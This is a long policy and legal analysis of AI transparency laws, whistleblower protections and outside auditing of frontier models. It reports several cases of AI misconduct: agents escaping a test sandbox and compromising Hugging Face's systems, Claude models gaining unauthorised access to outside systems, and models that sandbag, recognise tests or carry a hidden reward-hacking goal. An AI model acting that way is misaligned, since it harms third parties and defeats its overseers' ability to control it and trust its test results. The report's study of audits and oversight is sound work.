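A lawyer must keep a whistleblower's disclosures confidential and can advise her which log entries are likely to contain trade secrets. The company could still sue her for breach of contract. A court might refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone seeking legal advice about a crime or regulatory breach, but SB 53 does not settle the question. The lawyer could also forward the log to the attorney general, since the DTSA protects indirect disclosures to officials.

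**An outside evaluator** may understand the log better than any official. If the company has hired the evaluator and the engineer's job includes sharing such logs, she has permission and needs no immunity. Employer and employee may disagree about how far that permission extends, as they did when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The Associated Press reported that the dispute involved contacts with the evaluator METR. If the engineer lacks permission, she could argue that she was reporting indirectly to the attorney general through the evaluator, but that argument relies on an uncertain reading of the DTSA. Her position would be much stronger if she went to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose staff are federal officials.

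Telling **a journalist** could bring the incident to public attention fastest, but the company could dismiss the engineer, sue her for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets, and ask a court to stop further disclosures. She might defeat the trade-secret claim by showing that the entries she sent had no commercial value, but that would not defeat the contract claim. California's shield law protects journalists from contempt of court if they refuse to name a source, but it does not protect the engineer if the company identifies her from its own access records.

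### Can developers overturn disclosure laws?

Developers have also challenged disclosure laws in court. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary covers 12 topics, including the sources of the data and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted works. The law applies to models released since 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no exception for trade secrets (Hattingh 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*).

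OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries of their training data under AB 2013, California's training data law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, sued the state's attorney general on 29 December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law takes its property without compensation, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

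The property claim rests on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data. The US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. Monsanto had given regulators some of its data under a promise of confidentiality, and publishing those data later would be a taking, but the government could publish data that Monsanto submitted after the promise ended. The outcome depends on whether a company could reasonably expect secrecy when it invested in the information. In 2002 a federal appeals court found such an expectation without any explicit promise, and struck down a state law that would have let officials publish the ingredients of tobacco products.

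Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal xAI's secrets, because a company can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of selling in the state, and that companies are free to reject that condition. This argument is weaker for models already released, since their developers can no longer choose to stay out of the market.

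In March 2026 a federal district court refused to block the law while the case continued. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that the court accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but criticised xAI's "generalized, abstract" pleading. The court saw a "distinct possibility" that the free-speech claim would succeed, which was not enough for an injunction, and found too little in the record to support the vagueness claim. A company making a trade secret claim like xAI's must describe its secrets specifically enough to show that they exist, though courts can keep these descriptions confidential.

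SB 53 is less vulnerable to the property claim because it exempts trade secrets. But Hattingh warns that the exemption may encourage developers to expect secrecy, which would strengthen their case against a stricter law later.

The free-speech claim is a greater threat to SB 53. Its success depends on how strictly courts review laws that compel companies to publish information. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. Under the more lenient *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, a state can require factual and uncontroversial information about a product if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the district court applied an intermediate standard, and that a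 broad ruling for xAI on appeal could also undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, and 28 scholars and civil society groups joined the defence of AB 2013 with their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which compares the required summary to an ingredient label. The brief also cites a safety framework that xAI published on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued.

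Two earlier decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court hearing the case, suggest which disclosures a state can require. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate categories of content probably violated the First Amendment. On 9 November 2026, it ruled on two climate laws. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that companies must report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but the state probably cannot make them report supply-chain emissions or publish climate-related financial risk reports. The court objected that the risk reports required "subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue", according to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026).

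The release date and extent of outside testing that SB 53 requires companies to disclose for a model look like the emissions figures, because they are facts about the company's own product. A safety framework's account of catastrophic risks and the measures against them looks more like the climate-risk reports. California could reply that a framework describes procedures the company has chosen and must follow, and that the state has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in informing investors. The climate ruling concerned preliminary injunctions and did not mention AI, so its effect on SB 53 is uncertain.

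The judges in xAI's appeal appeared sceptical of the company at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They cited recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. By early December the court had not ruled, and AB 2013 remained in force.

### Secrecy from whom?

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. xAI told the district court that developers spend heavily to find high-quality data and that forced disclosure would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). A company has less reason to pay for developing training data or safety tests if it must share them with competitors. Disclosure can also create security risks. A detailed account of how a developer protects its model weights could help someone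 steal them, and transcripts from a biological weapons evaluation may contain the instructions that safeguards are meant to block.

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Sonia Katyal argues that secrecy also shields private systems from accountability. Because many algorithms are proprietary, she writes, they are hard to examine through legal discovery or public scrutiny. Courts have often denied criminal defendants access to the source code of software that produced evidence against them. Victims may not know they have a claim. If Facebook's software never shows a woman a job advertisement, she cannot tell that she missed it. Katyal therefore looks beyond the state to codes of conduct, impact statements and especially whistleblowers, who can reveal what outsiders cannot discover.

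Katyal wrote mainly about discrimination, where publishing the evidence seldom endangers anyone, but some evidence about the most capable AI models is itself dangerous. This is a strong reason to keep weapons-related transcripts off a public website, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an official or a vetted reviewer who can store them securely. Developers can also show commercial secrets to such people without revealing them to competitors. SB 53 partly follows this approach by having developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries confidentially. But the developers write those documents themselves, and the Act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect the logs behind them.

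## What can be learned by testing the models, and what stays hidden?

Outsiders who cannot get a company's records can still examine its product. Anyone with an account can ask a model thousands of questions and save the answers, and trade secret law generally allows people to study a product they obtained lawfully. But SB 53 mostly regulates what developers do, and a model's answers are only indirect evidence of that.

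### Levels of access

A tester with black-box access, which every customer has, can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot see its weights, training or logs. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the company's servers. A tester who has the weights can run the model independently, without the company's filters, and study the numerical activity inside it. Internal logs and documents include transcripts of earlier tests, monitoring alerts and risk assessments.

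| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That the model can do something dangerous, or that a safeguard failed | Abilities the model did not show; what the developer knew |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that ordinary queries did not bring out; how well safeguards survive further training | Why the model behaves as it does; what the developer knew |
| Weights | How a fixed copy behaves without filters; some of the internal causes of its behaviour | How the company tests, uses and monitors the model |
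| Internal logs and documents | What happened, who noticed and when, and whether the company followed its framework | Anything the company did not record or has not found |

A test that finds a problem proves more than one that finds none. Suppose a developer states that its model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon. One transcript of the model giving such help disproves the statement, but 10,000 refusals do not confirm it, because a differently worded question might have worked. Even that transcript is not enough to prove a violation of SB 53, since the developer may have made its statement reasonably and in good faith. More access to the model would not settle that question, because even a full copy of the weights contains no record of what the company's staff knew or did.

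### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. They wrote that queries can miss rare failures and reveal little about why a failure happens or whether a repair has removed its cause. Access to weights allows more powerful searches for failures, and documents help auditors decide where to look. To address developers' possible concerns about leaked weights, they suggested that auditors could work through controlled interfaces or at secure sites, under legal agreements like those in other audited industries.

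An experiment the next year tested part of this argument. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of earning high scores from the automated systems that grade models' answers during training, including by exploiting those systems' known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, while the team that could only send queries did not. This suggests that access matters, but there were only four teams, and the unsuccessful one lacked both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which of the two mattered more.

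Even testers with access to a model's weights may not be able to tell whether it is hiding abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute trained some models to underperform on purpose and challenged a separate team to identify them. The team could not reliably do so, even with access to the models' internals. Further training did bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved the scores of models that had hidden nothing, so a higher score after training did not prove concealment.

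More recent work treats access as a matter of degree. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. An evaluator who gets a model's weights three days before release may learn less than one who gets more limited access for two months.

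Evaluators have also begun to get more access in practice. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw reasoning, the working text that companies usually withhold or summarise. METR (2026) said in a June progress report that deeper access had let it put limits on the risk without caveats its earlier projects had needed.

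An auditor needs all this access to declare a model safe, because that requires ruling failures out. A watchdog or plaintiff has an easier task, since one well-documented failure may be enough to start an investigation. Black-box testing is therefore more useful for private enforcement than for certification, provided the failure is visible in a model the public can use.

### Permission to test

Even this limited testing can break a company's rules. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have forbidden users to bypass safety measures, but testing those measures often involves bypassing them. A company that objects can close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. Criminal liability has been less likely since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court narrowed the main federal law against hacking, but researchers without a legal department may not want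 to rely on that.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for people who test a company's models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A legal safe harbour would be the company's promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. Malicious users might call themselves researchers, so the paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre to pass reports to every developer affected, because a flaw found in one company's model often exists in others.

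The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a limited safe harbour. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing models or publishing findings. Evaluators must meet conditions such as not disrupting the service and following the company's disclosure policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. The promise covers models on the market, so it gives no one access to models that a company keeps for itself. SB 53 has no safe harbour for researchers.

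Safeguards can obstruct outside investigators even when nobody objects to their work. After an AI agent broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attacker's logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own computers. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company.

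### Why good tests miss breaches

Some of the riskiest models never reach the public. The model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was a research prototype that only a few people at OpenAI used. Anthropic's most capable model in mid-July 2026, which it calls Model 2, was also internal. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report on a model until the company releases it. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised Anthropic because the framework it wrote for legal compliance contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

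A company may also run a public model in a form that customers never see. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack, but the copies involved ran without the classifiers that block dangerous requests because OpenAI wanted to measure the model's full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, an outsider could have tested the commercial version thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

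Companies also change models after releasing them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less willing to follow an instruction to reason step by step. A watchdog that reports a dangerous answer in March may be unable to reproduce it in June, and the company can reply that it has fixed the problem. Testers should therefore record the date, the exact version and the full exchange. SB 53 requires a new transparency report if a change is substantial, but an outsider may not be able to tell whether it is.

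A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Models might also underperform on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, as Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. METR (2026) had raised the problem of test awareness in March, after reading an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It also found that Anthropic's assessment had missed some misbehaviour. Good test results, whether from the company or an outsider, are therefore weaker evidence for the company's safety claims than they seem.

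### Who detected the attack on Hugging Face?

The attack began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. They found a way out and looked for the test answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except those for Hugging Face's disclosure, which come from its own account.

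| Date (2026) | Event | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in other training runs reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team sees forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | Responders investigate a server that agents had crashed | They find that someone has taken administrator-level control of it |
| 8 July | Agents in the resumed cyber tests reach the public internet | Nothing |
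| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent | They learn that Hugging Face has been attacked |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected | They do not suspect their own models |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | They trace it to a cyber test but not to Hugging Face |
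| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | They conclude that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' involvement | |

Estimates of how long the attack lasted depend on the chosen starting point. The California Department of Justice, which is suing OpenAI over the incident, puts it at about two and a half days. Hugging Face's later report dates the attacker's activity to 9–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Twelve days passed between the agents reaching the internet and OpenAI realising that they had probably attacked another company.

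OpenAI's accounts also differ in emphasis on who found the problem. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. California's complaint cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only after hearing from Hugging Face. The technical report partly reconciles the two. OpenAI's own tool raised an alert on 19 July, but the alert was about agents attacking OpenAI. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its own systems, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

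Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reconstructed what the attacker did. But it could not have identified the attacker by testing GPT-5.6 Sol through a customer account, because the attack came mainly from a different model. OpenAI had the models and their transcripts but did not know there was a victim. Hugging Face published its findings before it knew who was responsible, so OpenAI could compare them with its own logs when the alert came three days later.

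Few victims would have found and published as much as Hugging Face, an AI company with security staff, its own detection software and the hardware to run a large model. A hospital or a small business might have noticed only that some files had been opened, and might not have published anything. Detection by victims is therefore likely to work best for attacks on technically capable companies.

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, to assess how the models had behaved. The two organisations planned to publish their own findings.

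### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, including some unreleased ones. The August 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Anthropic reasoned that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if those judgments were wrong.

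METR published its assessment of this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and did not have the deeper access that Anthropic has since offered evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It did neither, but METR made small changes to wording and method after hearing Anthropic's comments.

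METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Capabilities are rising, so if the models' limited capabilities are the main protection, the same safeguards may not be enough for their successors.

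Examples left out of the public version of the report led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring. This does not in itself make the public report unlawful, because SB 53 makes allowances for redaction and good faith. But an attorney general or a plaintiff can learn from the review which records to ask for.

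METR's next engagement with Anthropic went much deeper. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This time Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

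In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider could hardly have raised this doubt, because the evidence was mostly inside the company. The public now knows that a well-informed reviewer has this doubt, but it cannot check most of the reasons.

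So the review with the most access was published without much of its evidence, while the one with the least access was published in full. Anthropic has a legitimate interest in keeping its research methods from rivals, and METR's conclusions are useful even without the supporting data. But readers then have to trust METR, whose access depends on the companies it evaluates. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the acceleration study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR, which takes no money from AI labs, has since tightened its rules so that a researcher in that position would have to step aside.

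METR's access also depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but without a law requiring audits, it could end the arrangement. METR cannot compel evidence or impose a penalty, and Anthropic can decide which of METR's findings a plaintiff gets to read.

### When the developer does not know either

Developers can also lack evidence about their own models. On 30 July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems in three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering files to share with METR. They revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481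 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them, or 2%, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

For about seven months, Anthropic had a record of one of its models breaking into someone else's system but did not know what the record showed. OpenAI has had similar difficulties. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI runs several evaluations at once and that these sometimes produce more data than its staff can keep up with.

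This makes it harder to prove what a company knew, and several legal duties depend on that. If an incident counts as discovered under SB 53 only once a person has understood what happened, an unread transcript does not start the 15-day reporting period, however clear its contents. The ban on false statements has the same weakness. If Anthropic had declared on 30 July that there had been exactly three incidents, the statement would have been false, but the company could have cited its search of 141,000 transcripts as evidence of good faith. A court would then have had to decide whether that search was reasonable.

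Knowledge can also be scattered among employees. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call responders saw agents using a shared server as a message board in June, but the leaders of incident response did not grasp the significance of this in early July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The difference in what the two groups understood may not help OpenAI much in court, because California's Civil Code generally treats an employer as having notice of what its employees know and ought to pass on. But a plaintiff would still have to show what each responder understood, which requires messages and testimony that are likely to come only from discovery or an insider.

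Ignorance is a weaker defense under general law. In a negligence case, a plaintiff can argue that a reasonable developer would have monitored its tests and noticed the escape, whether or not this one did. The early warnings in OpenAI's own chronology would help the plaintiff, even if nobody senior understood them at the time.

No team of lawyers could read 481 million transcripts. Anthropic needed an AI model to search its own transcripts, and a union or NGO that obtained the logs would need comparable tools, a secure place to run them and enough technical knowledge to recognise an incident. The search would also depend on the company having kept the logs.

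Before suing, a researcher or victim can make it easier to prove what a company knew by sending it a dated report of the incident with the relevant records attached. The report gives the company a reason to search its logs and makes it difficult for the company to claim later that nobody had noticed. OpenAI could argue about what its staff understood on 27 June or 5 July, but it would find it much harder to argue that it had discovered nothing by the end of 20 July, when Hugging Face had confirmed that the two companies' evidence matched.

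## What may an AI company employee report, to whom, and with what protection?

A developer's employees are the people best placed to read its transcripts and incident messages. An employee who reports what she has seen risks her job, and sometimes unvested shares or a work visa. Her protection in the United States depends on where she works and what she reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, although state laws and industry-specific federal laws protect some of them. The table compares the main laws that AI company staff could use and a federal bill that would add to them.

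| Law | Protected people | What they may report | Outside recipients | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | A breach of any law | Any government or law enforcement agency | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California Labor Code, section 1107.1 (added by SB 53) | Covered employees of frontier developers | A breach of SB 53, or a danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authorities | Damages, legal fees, early injunction |
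| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Employees and contractors, current or former | A breach of federal law involving AI, a danger the company has not dealt with, or a security weakness | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Employees of public companies and of their contractors | Fraud on shareholders and some other frauds | Federal agencies, Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
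| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, current or former, and individual contractors | A breach of any law, or a danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | A breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | National authorities, the AI Office, sometimes the public | Set by each member state |

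### What Californian employees may report

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, covers employees in every industry. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, an employer may not prevent an employee from reporting a suspected breach of law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the law was broken, so the protection can apply even if she is wrong. It also applies if reporting problems is part of her job, as it is for many safety staff.

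SB 53 gave these employees much more to report, because it turned some safety failures that had been lawful into breaches of state law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives examples, including an unreported critical safety incident, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk and a failure to follow the company's own framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project did not know how widely OpenAI was using the model internally. An OpenAI employee in California who knew this and reasonably believed that the framework required safeguards that were missing could have told the attorney general. The employee would have had less to report if the framework had been vaguer about which safeguards it required.

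Under section 1107.1, covered employees (the staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents) may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The section protects such a report only if it goes to a recipient the Act lists, such as the attorney general or a federal authority. An employee who sent it to the Office of Emergency Services or the local police would probably have no protection under either section. The Act does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that it includes members of Congress.

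### If the company retaliates

Suppose a safety engineer reports a missed incident deadline in March and the company dismisses her in May, citing poor performance. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it need not have been the main one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Poor reviews from before March would support the company's case, but evidence that it kept colleagues with similar reviews would weaken it.

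The same rule applies under sections 1102.5 and 1107.1. The California Supreme Court confirmed it for section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), so an employee does not also have to prove that the company's stated reason was a pretext.

A covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order against the company before trial. According to the text in AGORA, she need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. Such an order could matter more than later damages to someone who needs her salary or whose visa depends on her job.

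Plaintiffs who win under section 1107.1 can recover reasonable legal fees. Those who win under section 1102.5 have been able to do so since 2020, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Without this rule, plaintiffs could have to spend much of their award on legal fees.

The civil penalty for retaliation is small. Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101* gives it as up to $10,000 per employee for each violation of section 1102.5, which is 0.002% of the annual revenue of a developer at SB 53's $500 million threshold. The penalty may not apply at all when a company punishes someone for reporting a danger that breaks no law, because only section 1107.1 protects such reports and the penalty is in section 1102.5.

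Damages are a stronger deterrent than the penalty. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported data showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers. At that rate, an engineer's lost earnings would exceed the maximum penalty within a week. But even several years of her pay would be a minor cost to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

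### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously within the company if they believe in good faith that their information shows a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that a report does not go to any officer or director accused in it.

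A report through the company's internal channel, like a dated report from a victim, makes it harder for the company to argue later that it had not discovered an incident. After the next quarterly briefing, its directors would also find it hard to claim they did not know. An employee whose monthly update contains no real information has a reason to go to the attorney general.

The Act requires only that the channel be "reasonable" and leaves most of its design to the company. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees may hesitate to use a channel run by the company's lawyers, because those lawyers owe their duty to the company. Nothing expressly forbids the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which may be easy if only a few people could have known the facts. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but protection from retaliation under section 1107.1 requires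 reasonable cause. An employee with an honest but poorly founded fear could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under that section if the company dismissed her.

The channel may still be useful even if nobody takes a report outside the company. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, cite research finding that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The summary will give some idea of how many people report externally, but the Act requires no such figures for internal reports.

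### Who and what California leaves out

Contractors are the largest group outside California's protection, though an earlier version of SB 53 would have covered them. AI companies often hire them to red-team models, which means attacking the models to find weaknesses. Staff of outside evaluators such as METR also have no protection from retaliation by the developer. Gitau and colleagues note that evaluators may see a lab selectively reporting test results or understating a model's abilities. If an evaluator's employee in California reports this to the state, section 1102.5 should stop her employer from punishing her, but it does not stop the lab from ending its partnership with that employer.

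SB 53 also leaves unclear who counts as a "covered employee." The Institute for Law & AI thinks the term probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court could limit it to the few responsible for catastrophic risks. A broad reading might include everyone in information security, because SB 53's whistleblower provisions count a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it damages only property. OpenAI's on-call responders are a difficult case. Keeping servers running is not obviously a safety job, but these responders were among the first people to see the warning signs in June 2026, when agents were using a shared server as a message board.

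A covered employee's report of a danger that breaks no law must also meet the Act's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. A near-certain accident that would kill 40 people does not qualify, while a much less likely one that would kill 60 might. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this threshold will deter people from reporting, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of AI failure with much confidence. It knows of no similar threshold in other states' laws.

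The harm must also arise from a "single incident". If a model gave dangerous advice that killed hundreds of people in separate homes over a year, the deaths might not count together. The type of harm matters too. A model could present a catastrophic risk if it attacked a power grid on its own, but probably not if it carried out the same attack under a person's direction. An employee who can identify a breach of SB 53 or another law can avoid all these limits, because she does not need to estimate casualties.

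Limiting protection to people responsible for handling critical safety incidents is likely to produce better-informed reports, as the Institute for Law & AI accepts, and this helps when officials have little technical expertise. A high threshold also keeps the attorney general from having to assess every disagreement about a model. But these arguments are weaker grounds for excluding contractors, since a contracted red-teamer may know more about a model's dangers than most of the company's permanent staff.

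Even a protected report may not lead to any action. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. California's suit against OpenAI suggests one possible solution, because it relies partly on public nuisance, a claim that does not require a breach of a safety statute. No court has yet decided whether public nuisance applies to an AI developer's tests.

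### The federal bill

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close several of these gaps. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House has a companion bill. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report one of three things:

- a violation of federal law related to AI;
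- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths that a danger must threaten before an employee may report it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the bill's phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law protecting federal employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before those employees may speak up.

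Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees, and her employer could not force her into private arbitration. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but it adopts the complaint procedure of a federal aviation law, which has a 90-day deadline. A worker who waited longer than that to complain might lose her claim before she could reach a court.

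The bill would protect fewer reports about SB 53 violations than its breadth suggests. Gitau and colleagues point out that it covers breaches of federal law but not state law. To be protected, an employee who told Congress that her company had hidden an incident from California would have to show a danger that the company had failed to deal with, or identify a federal violation. The words "appropriately respond" are also a problem, because an employer could argue that almost any response was appropriate. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete those words, add breaches of state AI laws and cover anyone with access to a non-public model under a written agreement.

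They also want "back pay" to expressly include equity. Shares make up 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic, according to the figures they cite, and courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares. If an engineer with a $557,000 annual pay package, half of it equity, were out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $1.1 million if the court counted both her salary and her shares. If it counted only her salary, she would receive $557,000, which would only replace what she had lost.

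The National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and the Center for AI Policy endorse the bill. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, announced a letter from 22 groups to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

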